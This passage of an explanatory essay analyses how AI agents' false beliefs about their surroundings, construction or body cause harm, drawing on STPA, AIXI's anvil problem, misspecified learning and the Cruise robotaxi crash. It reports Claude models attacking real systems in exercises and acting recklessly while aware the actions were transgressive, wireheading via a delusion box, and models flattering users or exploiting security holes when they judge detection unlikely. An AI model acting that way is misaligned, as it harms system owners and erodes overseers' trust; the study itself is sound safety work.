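# AI systems that are wrong about themselves or their surroundings, and the harm that follows

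## How a wrong belief becomes a harmful action

An AI system that runs commands on a computer or steers a car acts on its beliefs about the world, its own construction and its body, if it has one. Some of those beliefs will be false. A system with acceptable goals can then do damage, because its actions depend on its beliefs as well as its goals. For example, a system asked to free up disk space might delete a folder because it believes the folder holds temporary files. If the folder actually holds the only copy of a company's accounts, the accounts are lost.

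Safety engineers know the problem from older machines. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a manual for finding hazards in engineered systems, uses the example of an aircraft's automatic brakes. The brake command is necessary after landing but dangerous during a normal take-off. Designers would never include a command that was always unsafe, so to judge whether a command is dangerous, engineers have to ask when the controller will issue it, which depends on what the controller takes the situation to be. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) similarly concludes, from cases where its Claude models attacked real systems during simulated exercises, that whether an action is aligned (in keeping with what the developers want) or harmful depends on how the model understands its situation.

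### What a system can be wrong about

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools or a body to complete a task. Its world model is whatever it uses to represent its surroundings and predict what its actions will do. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers also apply the term "world model" to video generators, learned simulators and much else, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of some aspect of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making.

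Formally, the agent and the world interact in a loop. The world is in some state, and the agent receives an observation that may show only part of it. The agent chooses an action based on its task and everything it has observed and done so far. The action changes the state, and the agent receives a new observation. The agent never has direct access to the state, only to this history. It also may not know which environment it is in. In Zhu's formalism, each environment has its own rules, and the agent has to infer the relevant ones from what it observes. For example, it may have to infer whether it is in a test or in real use.

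An AI agent can be said to have beliefs in the sense that its choices reveal the probabilities it acts on, whatever it may write about itself. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent which can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals, with a success rate not too far below the best possible, must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They also showed how to extract the model by giving the agent goals of the form "bring about A or B", where it cannot pursue both, and observing which it pursues. Each choice shows which option the agent treats as more likely to succeed, and enough choices identify the probabilities. The original proof assumed an agent that sees its whole environment; *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part.

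The self-model is the part of the world model that represents the system itself: its abilities, memory, tools, permissions and body. Embodiment is the physical body and sensors through which a system acts, such as a car or a robot. (Zhu stretches the word to cover the interfaces and tools of a purely digital agent. Those fit better under the system's construction.)

A system can be wrong about its surroundings, as when an agent mistakes a live customer database for a test copy. It can be wrong about its own construction, as when an assistant promises to remember a patient's allergy next week but cannot store anything beyond the conversation. It can also be wrong about its body, as when a warehouse robot treats its gripper as empty and swings the crate it is holding into a shelf. The boundaries between these kinds of error are not sharp, as the best-documented example from engineering shows.

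### From signal to damage

According to *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), the Mars Polar Lander crashed during its descent to Mars even though no component had failed. The lander deployed its legs as planned. Sensors in the footpads picked up vibration that was within their design limits and sent the computer a momentary signal, as required. The computer treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines, as its specification prescribed for a lander on the ground. But the lander was still in the air, and it hit the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour.

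A modern agent goes through the same steps as the lander. It receives an input or instruction (for the lander, the signal) and forms a belief (that it is on the ground). It then predicts what an action would do (cutting the engines on the ground would do no harm). The lander's designers had made this prediction in advance, but a language model makes its own. The agent then chooses an action, and the action has its effect. At some point in this sequence, there should have been a check that compared the belief with other evidence, such as an altitude reading.

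System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method taught in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, separates a controller's beliefs, called its "process model", from its decision rule. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies this distinction to AI. The distinction helps locate the fault in an accident. The lander's rule, to turn the engines off after touchdown, was good, but its process model was wrong. Thomas, following the cyberneticist Ashby, lists four things that a controller needs: a suitable goal, the power to affect the system, a way to find out the system's state, and a model of the system. In the accidents relevant here, the controller has the goal and the power but lacks one of the other two.

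STPA also covers accidents in which the controller issues the right command but the command is not carried out properly. With language-model agents, these accidents are hard to separate from those caused by false beliefs. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that have a benign goal but pass the wrong details to a tool, such as the wrong recipient for an email, through hallucination or misunderstanding. If the agent thought the address was right, the cause is again a false belief. The paper also cites ToolEmu, a 2024 test in which even the safest agent failed in its use of tools 23.9% of the time. Agents have changed a great deal since then, so the figure doesn't indicate current rates, but these errors shouldn't be thought of as rare.

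*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) recommends a final check called a shield, a separate system that verifies that an action is safe before it takes effect. A data-centre cooling system used one. A person who must confirm an irreversible action does the same job. Either helps only to the extent that it has information the agent lacks. For example, a shield that read the same footpad signal as the lander would have approved the engine shutdown.

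An agent's false beliefs often come from its operator. The operator may tell it something untrue, as in Anthropic's exercises, where the instructions said there was no internet access, although there was. The operator may also leave something out. Shah and colleagues give the example of hospitals, where staff pass on important information by word of mouth, so a system that reads only the digital records will miss it.

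Training data is another source of wrong beliefs, because a language model learns about the world up to some date and is used after that date. Anthropic reports that one Claude model took the year 2026 on a system's clock as proof that the environment was staged. Presumably, the model's sense of the present came from older text. A system can also misinterpret accurate data, as the lander did.

A fourth source is harder to repair. The true state of affairs may be one that the system's model has no room for. If a model gives a possibility a probability of zero, no amount of evidence will raise it, because updating on evidence multiplies the probability that is already there. Near-zero cases are common even in capable agents, and the result of Richens and colleagues shows why. Write $P$ for the true probability that an action leads to a given outcome and $\hat P$ for the probability in the model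 extracted from the agent. Then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $n$ is the longest chain of sub-goals the agent can handle and $\delta$ measures how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible. Set $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0$, which describes a very good agent. For an outcome with a probability of 50%, the error is at most about 7 percentage points. For an outcome with a probability of 0.1%, the bound allows an error of about 0.45 points, more than four times the probability itself. An agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the bound. General competence therefore says little about whether an agent is right about unusual events, and accidents tend to be unusual events.

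Finally, a system may fail to re-check, which lets an error from any of the other sources last long enough to do damage. As a remedy, Leveson and Thomas recommend that designers write down, for each of a controller's responsibilities, what information it needs and what feedback would provide it. An automatic brake needs to detect that the aircraft has landed, so it gets switches that sense weight on the wheels. An agent that must leave real systems alone needs information about which systems are real. If its only source is a sentence in its instructions, it has no feedback on that point.

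### A worked example

Suppose that an agent in a security exercise comes across a server. Breaking into it brings a gain of 1, in progress on the task. If the server is a prop, that is the end of the story. If it is real, the break-in also does harm of 100 to whoever owns it. Let $p$ be the chance that the server is real. The expected result of breaking in is

$$1 - 100p$$

which is positive only if $p$ is below 1%. An agent that believes $p$ to be 0.5% expects +0.5 and goes ahead. But suppose that a careful observer with the same evidence would put the chance at 80%. Then the expected result is −79. The agent weighed the harm at its full value and got its sums right. It started from the wrong number.

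A much smaller error would also be enough. When the possible loss is a hundred times the possible gain, even a 2% chance that the server is real brings the expected result down to −1, so an agent that is 98% sure the server is a prop should still leave it alone.

Such an agent should also be easy to stop. Its 0.5% belief that the server is real means odds of 1 to 199, and the 1% threshold means odds of 1 to 99, so one clue that is a little more than twice as likely to appear on a real server as on a prop would be enough to stop it. An agent that held this belief and cared about the harm would also look for clues if it could do so with a few commands. With a perfect check, it would break in only when the server was a prop, and its expected payoff would be 0.995, against 0.5 without the check. By its own mistaken estimate, the check is therefore worth 0.495, nearly half of everything it stands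 to gain from the break-in.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. A well-calibrated system completes 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance of completing. Overconfidence is the amount by which the predicted success rate exceeds the actual rate. The example depends on whether the chance that a server is real is 0.5% or 2%, and a system that is well calibrated at 70% can still be wrong by a factor of four at such low probabilities. Detecting that error takes hundreds of comparable cases, since in 200 cases we would expect one real server at the lower rate and four at the higher.

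### Three explanations for the same act

When an agent has done harm and its reasoning text contains a false belief, that belief may not have caused the harm. At least three different things could have happened.

The wrong belief may have been an honest error. Either the agent's evidence supported it, or the agent misread the evidence for reasons unrelated to what it wanted to do next. The Mars lander's error was purely of this kind, because its computer had no motives.

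The error may have persisted because of biased reasoning, or reading evidence selectively in ways that favour an action already under way. The agent in the example keeps its estimate at 0.5% by explaining away each new clue.

Alternatively, the agent may have been indifferent to the harm, which requires no false belief. Anthropic uses the word recklessness for a model's tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. If an agent counts the harm at 1 instead of 100, an 80% chance that the server is real still leaves an expected value of +0.2, so the agent breaks in. Before the incidents became public, Anthropic had reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in the service of a user's goals. It also reported that analyses of the model's internal workings indicated awareness, at the time, that the actions were transgressive.

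Shah and colleagues make only one distinction here, between mistakes and misalignment. In a mistake, the AI system does not know that its output will cause harm that the developer did not intend. Their example is an agent running a power grid that causes an outage by overloading a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system causes such harm knowingly, but they define "knowing" very broadly. Harm counts as misalignment if the reason for it lies in the system or its training, even if the system could not put that reason into words. It counts as a mistake if the reason lies elsewhere, as when a system jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral.

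Under this definition, a system can be misaligned even if it sincerely believes its actions are legitimate. Shah and colleagues imagine a trading system whose training rewarded profit and penalised insider trading only when it was discovered. Training might select for a system that "honestly" believes its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraud. They class this as misalignment, which seems right because the penalties taught the system not to notice. Taken literally, though, the definition is too broad. It would also cover a model that gets the date wrong because its training data is stale, which most people would call a plain mistake.

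They also consider severe harm from mistakes fairly implausible, partly because defences against deliberate attackers should stop accidents too. "Severe" here means significant harm to humanity, which is a high threshold, and the argument depends on the defences being on. The usual safeguards were off in the Claude incidents because the exercises were meant to measure what the models could do without them.

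An observer cannot tell from a harmful action alone whether the agent had a wrong belief or did not care about harm. The method of Richens and colleagues can infer an agent's beliefs from its choices only because the agent's goal is already known. Other methods can infer the goal from the choices if the beliefs are known. If neither is known, a break-in to a server has at least two possible explanations: the agent cares about harm but thinks the server is fake, or it thinks the server is real and does not care.

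Changing the evidence can help distinguish honest error, biased reasoning and indifference. An agent that made an honest error should change its belief and stop the break-in when it sees clear signs that the server is real. An agent whose reasoning is biased changes its belief less than a fresh observer would when shown the same signs. An indifferent agent may well accept that the server is real and carry on. Anthropic ran experiments of this type on the Claude incidents, and they contributed to its decision to withdraw its first account, in which it had come close to attributing the incidents to honest error.

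Even this test will not always give a clear answer, because the explanations can contribute to each other. An agent that gives little weight to harm has little reason to check whether a target is real, so it can sincerely hold a false belief that persists because of its indifference.

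## Two theoretical agents whose errors survive learning

Theorists have described two agents whose honest errors persist even though both learn by the rules of probability and neither runs short of data. One is AIXI, an ideal learner that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. It considers every world that a computer could simulate, but treats itself as outside all of them. The other, from economics, learns with a model too simple to contain the truth, and its own behaviour keeps producing data that agree with the model.

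### AIXI

AIXI acts in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action and receives a percept, which combines an observation, such as a camera image, with a reward, which is a number. As *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) explains, AIXI tries to maximise its expected total reward from the present cycle to some final one. At cycle $t$ it chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

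where $a$ stands for actions, $e$ for percepts, $r$ for the rewards inside them and $m$ for the final cycle.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal computer, a machine that can run any program. Each program $p$ is a hypothesis about the world that takes AIXI's actions as input and produces percepts as output. The formula counts only programs that reproduce everything AIXI has seen so far. The length of a program in bits is $\ell(p)$, and every extra bit halves its weight. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* derives these weights by treating the program's bits as random coin flips, so a given ten-bit program has probability $2^{-10}$.

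Suppose only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. If the shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for pressing a button and the longer one predicts −10, the expected reward for pressing it is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. AIXI therefore prefers any action with an expected reward of 0.

The alternating maximums and sums represent AIXI's planning. AIXI averages over the percepts that might follow an action, assumes it will choose the best next action after each percept, and repeats this up to cycle $m$.

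No computer can carry out this calculation, so AIXI serves as a standard for real systems to approximate. According to *Goedel Machines*, an agent that plans with such a mixture of hypotheses eventually does as well as one that knew the true environment from the start. This result requires that the mixture include the true environment and that some single agent can achieve this in every environment in the mixture.

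### The anvil problem

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it assumes it acts on its environment from outside. They repeat a common comparison to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and has no reason to think the game is computing him. A real AI system runs on hardware inside the world it acts on. Researchers call the study of such agents embedded agency.

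Two features of the formula make AIXI a dualist. Each program receives AIXI's actions as input, so no program has to model how they are produced. The formula also takes a maximum over actions at every future cycle, which assumes that AIXI will still exist to choose them.

Now suppose that a good approximation of AIXI controls a robot arm and runs on a computer below a shelf that holds an anvil. Clearing the shelf earns a reward of 1, and the easiest way to clear it is to push the anvil off, onto the computer. If the computer survives, AIXI can expect a further 1,000 in rewards. Let $q$ be the probability AIXI assigns to its rewards ending when the anvil lands. Pushing gains 1 and has an expected loss of $1000q$, so AIXI pushes if $q$ is below 0.1%.

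Two programs that simulate the whole room in perfect physical detail, including the computer, show how $q$ could be so low. In both, the simulated arm moves when AIXI's actions arrive as input. The simulated computer doesn't control it, so the arm would keep moving after the anvil had crushed the computer. The programs differ in where they read the rewards. One reads them from the computer's memory and predicts that they end, while the other reads them from the cable leading to the computer and predicts that they continue. Both fit the whole history, since the computer has never broken. If the program that predicts the loss is ten bits longer, AIXI gives it a probability of 1 in 1,025, just under 0.1%, and pushes the anvil.

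This is the anvil problem. The agent could confirm that a falling anvil would destroy it only by being hit by one, and it could not learn from that because it would no longer exist.

The problem is sometimes overstated. AIXI has no dependable way of finding out that it can destroy itself, but it is not bound to do so. It can represent the loss of its rewards, because a program can output zero reward for ever. A program can also stop producing output, and Wyeth and Hutter's mathematics allows for this by letting the probabilities of what comes next add up to less than one when the interaction might end. Programs that stop add nothing to AIXI's expected reward, so an AIXI that gave them enough weight would protect its computer, at least while its rewards were positive. If it expected mostly negative rewards, it would prefer an ending worth zero. Its operators could also punish it for reaching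 towards the anvil, and it would learn to keep away, but this only works for dangers the operators have thought of.

### The delusion box

An agent whose hardware is inside its world also has access to its own inputs. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies agents modeled on AIXI under two assumptions. The first is that an agent can change its own inputs however it likes, using a device called the delusion box. The second is that the agent's code is part of the environment, which can read and overwrite it. The paper compares agents that seek reward, goals, accurate predictions or knowledge.

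LessWrong's *Delusion box* explains why a reward-seeking agent would use the box. The agent's utility depends only on its inputs, so if it can replace them with whatever input signals the highest reward, it will, regardless of the effect on the outside world.

An agent can enter the delusion box without believing anything false, though the box is often grouped with AIXI's mistakes about itself. The agent may correctly predict that the box will show it high rewards while the building burns down. Its goal concerns only the reward signal, so it gives the fire no weight. False beliefs come afterwards, because pursuing this goal cuts the agent off from the world, and it can no longer track what happens there.

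This kind of tampering with reward is usually called *wireheading*. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes defining the agent's utility over the state of the world, as represented in the agent's model, instead of over its inputs. An agent whose goal is to keep the building standing then gains nothing from a picture of a standing building. This removes the agent's incentive to deceive itself, but it doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes, because the agent's model may be inaccurate. The paper acknowledges this limit with the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

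### Putting AIXI inside its world

The most direct way to repair AIXI's dualism is to make it predict its own actions and percepts as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. It gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted its actions, so a hypothesis can gain weight by predicting the agent well even if it predicts the world badly. The agent's actions then change its beliefs about its surroundings.

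Wyeth and Hutter proved that this can go wrong in about the simplest environment possible, where the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. Ordinary AIXI has this rule among its hypotheses, so the probability it gives to the rewards that actually arrive stays above a fixed positive number, however long the run. For joint AIXI, there is some sequence of actions along which that probability falls to zero.

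The sequence must be one that no computer program can generate, and the proof assumes that an adversary picks it. Joint AIXI might never produce it when choosing for itself. Wyeth and Hutter also found that rescaling the probabilities to add up to one at each step lets the predictor learn every deterministic environment, even with adversarial actions. It is not known whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance. The theorem therefore shows that prediction can fail under unfavourable conditions, but doesn't establish that joint AIXI would mishandle an anvil. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) stresses that Wyeth and Hutter never offered joint AIXI as a good solution. It adds that joint AIXI is probably harder to compute than its own hypotheses, so its interactions with the world may produce a history that none of them describes.

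Another repair, Self-AIXI, gives the agent a separate model of itself. Elliot Catt, Jordi Grau-Moya, Hutter and colleagues proposed it in 2023. Self-AIXI doesn't search through all its possible future actions. It predicts what it will do from what it has done, and chooses

$$\arg\max_{a}\,Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h,a)$$

where $h$ is the history, $\xi$ is its model of the environment, $\zeta$ is its model of itself, and $Q$ is the reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) reports that under suitable assumptions Self-AIXI comes to do as well as AIXI, but that it still has to explore enough to get correct data about the world. Wyeth, Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, who analyse it further in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), think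 that it arguably describes human planning too, since people make plans without knowing what they will end up doing.

Self-AIXI has beliefs about itself, but they don't help much with the anvil. Wyeth and Hutter point out that it assumes the agent and environment are independent, so it uses percepts only to update its beliefs about the world, and its actions only to update its beliefs about itself. Watching anvils crush other computers would therefore teach it nothing about whether it will keep acting after an anvil lands on its own computer.

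Wyeth and Hutter think most highly of reflective AIXI, which Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. Ordinary AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses never include a world containing AIXI. Reflective AIXI's hypotheses can include systems as powerful as itself because it uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. A known procedure approximates reflective AIXI more closely the longer it runs. However, the agent still assumes unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

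AIXI's learning guarantee requires the truth to be among its hypotheses, and an ordinary AIXI that is part of its world therefore violates this condition. The truth is excluded for a technical reason involving the limits of what mathematics can define, but an agent with a small model can also lack the true hypothesis about something as ordinary as a file deletion.

### An agent that never checks

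Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, ask where learning leads when an agent's model is misspecified, meaning that none of the possibilities it considers is the true one. Their general theory covers many players, but one agent is enough here. Let $Q(y|x)$ be the true probability of result $y$ after action $x$, and let $Q_\theta(y|x)$ be the probability according to the version of the agent's model with parameter $\theta$. If the agent takes action $x$ with frequency $\sigma(x)$, the misfit of a version is

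$$K(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_{x}\sigma(x)\;\mathbb{E}_{Q(\cdot|x)}\!\left[\ln\frac{Q(Y|x)}{Q_\theta(Y|x)}\right]$$

The expectation is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only if the two match. A Berk-Nash equilibrium pairs a pattern of behaviour $\sigma$ with a belief. The behaviour must be the best available given the belief, and the belief must put all its weight on versions of the model with the smallest misfit.

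Bayesian updating favours versions with less misfit. After $t$ rounds, the odds in favour of a worse-fitting version have shrunk by a factor of roughly $e^{-td}$, where $d$ is the difference in misfit. With enough data, the agent becomes certain of the best-fitting version it has, however bad that version is. The behaviour of such a learner may never settle, but Esponda and Pouzo proved that if it does, it settles into a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

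In one example, an instructor praises or criticises students after a first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are independent, so a better one tends to follow a bad one whatever the instructor says. But she assumes that the second performance equals the first plus the effect of her feedback. If she criticises every below-average performance, she sees an average improvement of about 0.8 standard deviations after criticism and an equal decline after praise. She concludes that criticism works, and in equilibrium she criticises even some students who did better than average.

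The deletion case is simpler. Suppose that an agent often has to delete files, and can check each one first. Checking costs 1, and losing a file that someone needed costs 50. Without a check, 10% of deletions lose such a file. With a check, 1% do. The true expected costs are

$$\text{unchecked: } 0.10\times 50=5 \qquad\qquad \text{checked: } 1+0.01\times 50=1.5$$

so the agent should always check. But its model has one loss rate, $\lambda$, which it applies to checked and unchecked deletions alike. By its reckoning, an unchecked deletion costs $50\lambda$ and a checked one costs $1+50\lambda$. Whatever $\lambda$ is, checking looks like a waste of 1, so the agent never checks. All its data then come from unchecked deletions, 10% of which go wrong. It estimates $\lambda$ at 10%, expects an average cost of 5, and pays an average cost of 5. The misfit is exactly zero.

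Over a thousand deletions, the agent loses about 100 needed files when it could have lost 10. Nothing in its records points to a mistake. It would also pass a calibration test, the usual way to judge whether newer models know their limits better, because it predicts losses on 10% of its deletions and that is how often they occur. Its error is about what would have happened if it had checked. Esponda and Pouzo note that their measure doesn't restrict beliefs about actions the agent doesn't take, beyond what the model itself imposes, because those actions have zero weight in the sum.

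Experimenting would not cure this agent, but it would cure one whose model has separate loss rates for checked and unchecked deletions and which believes that both are 10%. This second agent would also never check, and its data would also never contradict it. If someone made it check 100 files, however, it would expect 10 losses, see about 1, and start checking. Economists call its position a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) explains that beliefs in such an equilibrium must agree with the results of the actions taken, whereas Berk-Nash equilibrium accepts the best available fit even when it is poor.

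The agent with a single loss rate would not. If it is made to check half of its deletions, its best estimate of $\lambda$ falls to 5.5%, the average of the two true rates. This estimate fits the data badly because no single rate matches both halves. The agent still calculates an expected loss of 2.75 for an unchecked deletion and 3.75 for a checked one. As soon as it is free to choose, it stops checking, and its estimate drifts back to 10%.

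### Epistemic traps in language models

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use this theory to explain why language models flatter users, make things up and deceive, and why training doesn't remove these habits. They use Berk-Nash rationalizability, a looser concept than equilibrium that also covers agents that cycle between actions forever.

Their model of flattery has two actions. The assistant can agree with a user's false statement or correct it, and the user then approves or doesn't. The assistant's belief has one parameter, $\theta$. It thinks that agreeing wins approval with probability $\theta$ and that correcting wins approval with probability $1-\theta$. It therefore can't represent a user who likes both, or neither. If a share $s$ of its answers agree with the user, and the true approval rates are $p_S$ for agreeing and $p_H$ for correcting, the best-fitting value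 is

$$\theta^*=s\,p_S+(1-s)(1-p_H)$$

and the assistant agrees when this exceeds one half. Their theorem works out the long-run behaviour for every combination of approval rates. The table gives an example from each of its four main regions.

| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | Assistant with the one-parameter belief | Assistant with correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | Corrects | Corrects |
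| 80% | 30% | Agrees | Agrees |
| 60% | 90% | Keeps to whichever it settled on | Corrects |
| 30% | 40% | Switches back and forth | Corrects |

In the example with rates of 60% and 90%, an assistant that always agrees wins approval 60% of the time, infers that correcting would win it only 40% of the time rather than the true 90%, and keeps agreeing. With rates of 30% and 40%, each action wins approval less than half the time, so taking it makes the other look better. An assistant with this belief is guaranteed to be honest only if honesty wins approval more than half the time and flattery less than half. It isn't enough for honesty to be rewarded more than flattery.

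Xu and colleagues model deception as a gamble. The agent can report honestly for a certain reward of 10, or exploit a security hole for +100 if it succeeds and −100 if it is caught. Exploiting has a higher expected reward than honesty only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. The agent's estimate of that chance must stay within a fixed interval, and when experience points outside the interval, the agent adopts the nearest end. By their second theorem, an agent whose whole interval lies below 45% will exploit forever, even if it is caught every time. An agent whose whole interval lies above 45% never exploits. If the interval straddles the threshold, honesty is stable when the real risk is above 45%, but an agent that underestimates the risk and has never tried to exploit has no data to correct its estimate.

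The tests of both theorems used six models: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. None received further training. In each of 50 rounds, the model made a choice after seeing its last ten choices and their results in its prompt.

In the flattery experiment, users made false claims, such as that the earth is flat, and the prompt told the model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score". The experiment varied how often correcting the user and agreeing with the user each won approval, over a grid of 100 combinations. The models reliably corrected the user when correcting often won approval and agreeing seldom did. When both responses often won approval, runs with the same approval rates ended with quite different behaviour. The models switched between the two responses most often when both seldom won approval. These results match the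 theorem.

Other kinds of learner would match this pattern too. A model that repeats whatever was just approved, and switches after disapproval, would also switch most where approval is rare. A model that correctly keeps two separate rates but rarely tries the alternative could also get stuck agreeing if agreement is approved often enough. The results count against the idea that these models act on full knowledge of the approval rates, though at most 50 rounds were too few to expect that anyway. They don't show that the models hold the one-parameter belief, because the researchers measured what the models chose and not what they expected from the alternative. Asking the models to predict the approval rate for the alternative would have been a sharper test. A model with the one-parameter belief that sees 60% approval for agreeing must predict 40% for correcting, so a prediction of 70% would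 show that this explanation is wrong.

The deception experiment gives weaker support, because the researchers wrote the beliefs into the system prompt. They told the overconfident agent that it estimated its risk of being caught at under 10% and that it would "rarely update this belief, even after failures". It kept exploiting almost every time, even when it was certain to be caught. They told the pessimistic agent that its risk was over 90% and that safety was its highest priority, which changes its goal as well as its belief. It almost never exploited, even at zero risk. These results show that models will follow an instruction to ignore evidence. A third prompt is more informative. It told the agent to estimate the risk from experience but to keep its estimate between 10% and 60%. Agents with this prompt exploited less as the risk rose, but often didn't stop when it passed 45%. Xu and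 colleagues interpret this as the fragile honesty their theory predicts, but poor arithmetic would also produce it.

*Epistemic Traps* therefore makes a good case that an agent with such a belief would resist correction, but its case that language models have such beliefs is poor. It proposes building in pessimism, so that an agent can't form the optimistic belief that makes a harmful action look worthwhile. That should work against overconfidence about getting caught, though the agent would miss some opportunities. It would not help the deletion agent, which uses a single loss rate for checked and unchecked deletions. If that rate were raised to 50%, the agent would expect a penalty of 25 for an unchecked deletion and 26 for a checked one, so it would expect worse results from deleting files but still wouldn't check them first.

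### Would a capable agent correct itself?

There is a well-known reason to expect errors like these to disappear as AI systems improve. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that goal-seeking systems of almost any design will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves, unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. In a talk published as Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he imagines a system whose designers have made it feel sick whenever it changes its own code. The system treats the nausea as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second agent to make the changes. The argument extends to beliefs. False beliefs lead an agent to make worse choices by its own standards, so it has a reason to find and correct them, whatever its goals are.

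The strength of that reason depends on how much the agent expects to gain from better information, given the beliefs it already has. The agent in the earlier security example had a reason to check because it gave some weight to the possibility that the server was real. The deletion agent gives no weight to the possibility that checking helps. Under every value of $\lambda$ it can conceive of, not checking is better by exactly 1, so no discovery about $\lambda$ could change its decision. It therefore values the information at zero, and would still do so if it reasoned more intelligently with the same model. Planning ahead doesn't help either. Esponda and Pouzo extended their convergence result to agents that plan ahead, under a condition that the deletion agent meets, and at equilibrium such agents expect to gain nothing from experiments.

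AIXI has the motive that Omohundro describes but lacks a safe way to act on it. In the anvil example, it assigns a probability of just under 0.1% to losing its rewards. It therefore expects to gain about 0.02 from pushing the anvil, but would expect to gain almost 1 if it could learn the truth first, so it would give up a lot of reward for a test. The obvious test, dropping an anvil on another computer, helps only if AIXI's hypotheses already connect its own rewards to what happens to machines like that one. Dropping the anvil on itself would settle the question but destroy AIXI. By contrast, the goals of a reward-seeking agent with access to a delusion box give it a reason to make its information worse.

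The argument is stronger when an error shows up in the agent's data. When someone makes the deletion agent check half its files, the records show losses of 10% in one half and 1% in the other, and no single rate fits both. An agent that tested its models against its data, and could build new ones, would notice this and give checked deletions their own rate. This requires the ability to question a model's form as well as its numbers. AIXI has this ability to an extreme degree, since many of its programs have separate loss rates for checked and unchecked deletions.

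Language models have read plenty of advice to look before deleting, so when real agents delete data by mistake, a missing concept is unlikely to be the reason. The trap is more plausible for a distinction that nobody wrote down, such as which of two similar folders a company's backups cover. An operator can find such a distinction by making the agent check some deletions at random and comparing losses between checked and unchecked deletions. If the true loss rate were 10%, 100 checked deletions would produce one loss or none only about once in 3,000 trials, so that result would be hard to dismiss as luck. The operator has to record the two groups separately because the agent would average them.

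## The Cruise robotaxi that misjudged its own collision

AIXI and the deletion agent are theoretical, but a real robotaxi seriously misjudged a collision in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. The robotaxi's software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

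The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a company that General Motors largely owned. It had no passengers and no human driver. In a filing with a California regulator, Cruise (2024) released two investigations. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Exponent relied on data and documents from Cruise, and the public version of its analysis blacks out many details of the software. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that its report leaves out General Motors' internal discussions.

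### Before the impact

According to Exponent's timeline, the robotaxi first detected the woman 38.3 seconds before its bumper touched her. It used lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and correctly classed her as a pedestrian. She stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal 7.9 seconds before contact. She took about 2.6 seconds to cross the robotaxi's lane, and the car sped up the whole time because it predicted she would be gone before it arrived. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that speeding up may have broken California law, which requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

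As predicted, the woman cleared the robotaxi's lane, but she then stopped in the next one because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The paths that the robotaxi predicted for her and the Nissan now showed a possible collision, but the software checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way, not whether they might hit each other. At −2.9 seconds the Nissan hit her at about 21.7 mph (35 km/h) without braking. The robotaxi was in the lane beside the Nissan's, travelling at 17.6 mph.

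She stayed on the Nissan for about 1.7 seconds, first on the hood and then on the roof. Within a second of that first collision, the robotaxi was tracking her only intermittently. She landed face down in its lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and the software last classified her correctly about 0.3 seconds before impact. The robotaxi braked 0.25 seconds before impact, but only because it had detected that something occupied the space ahead. It was still going 18.6 mph when it hit her.

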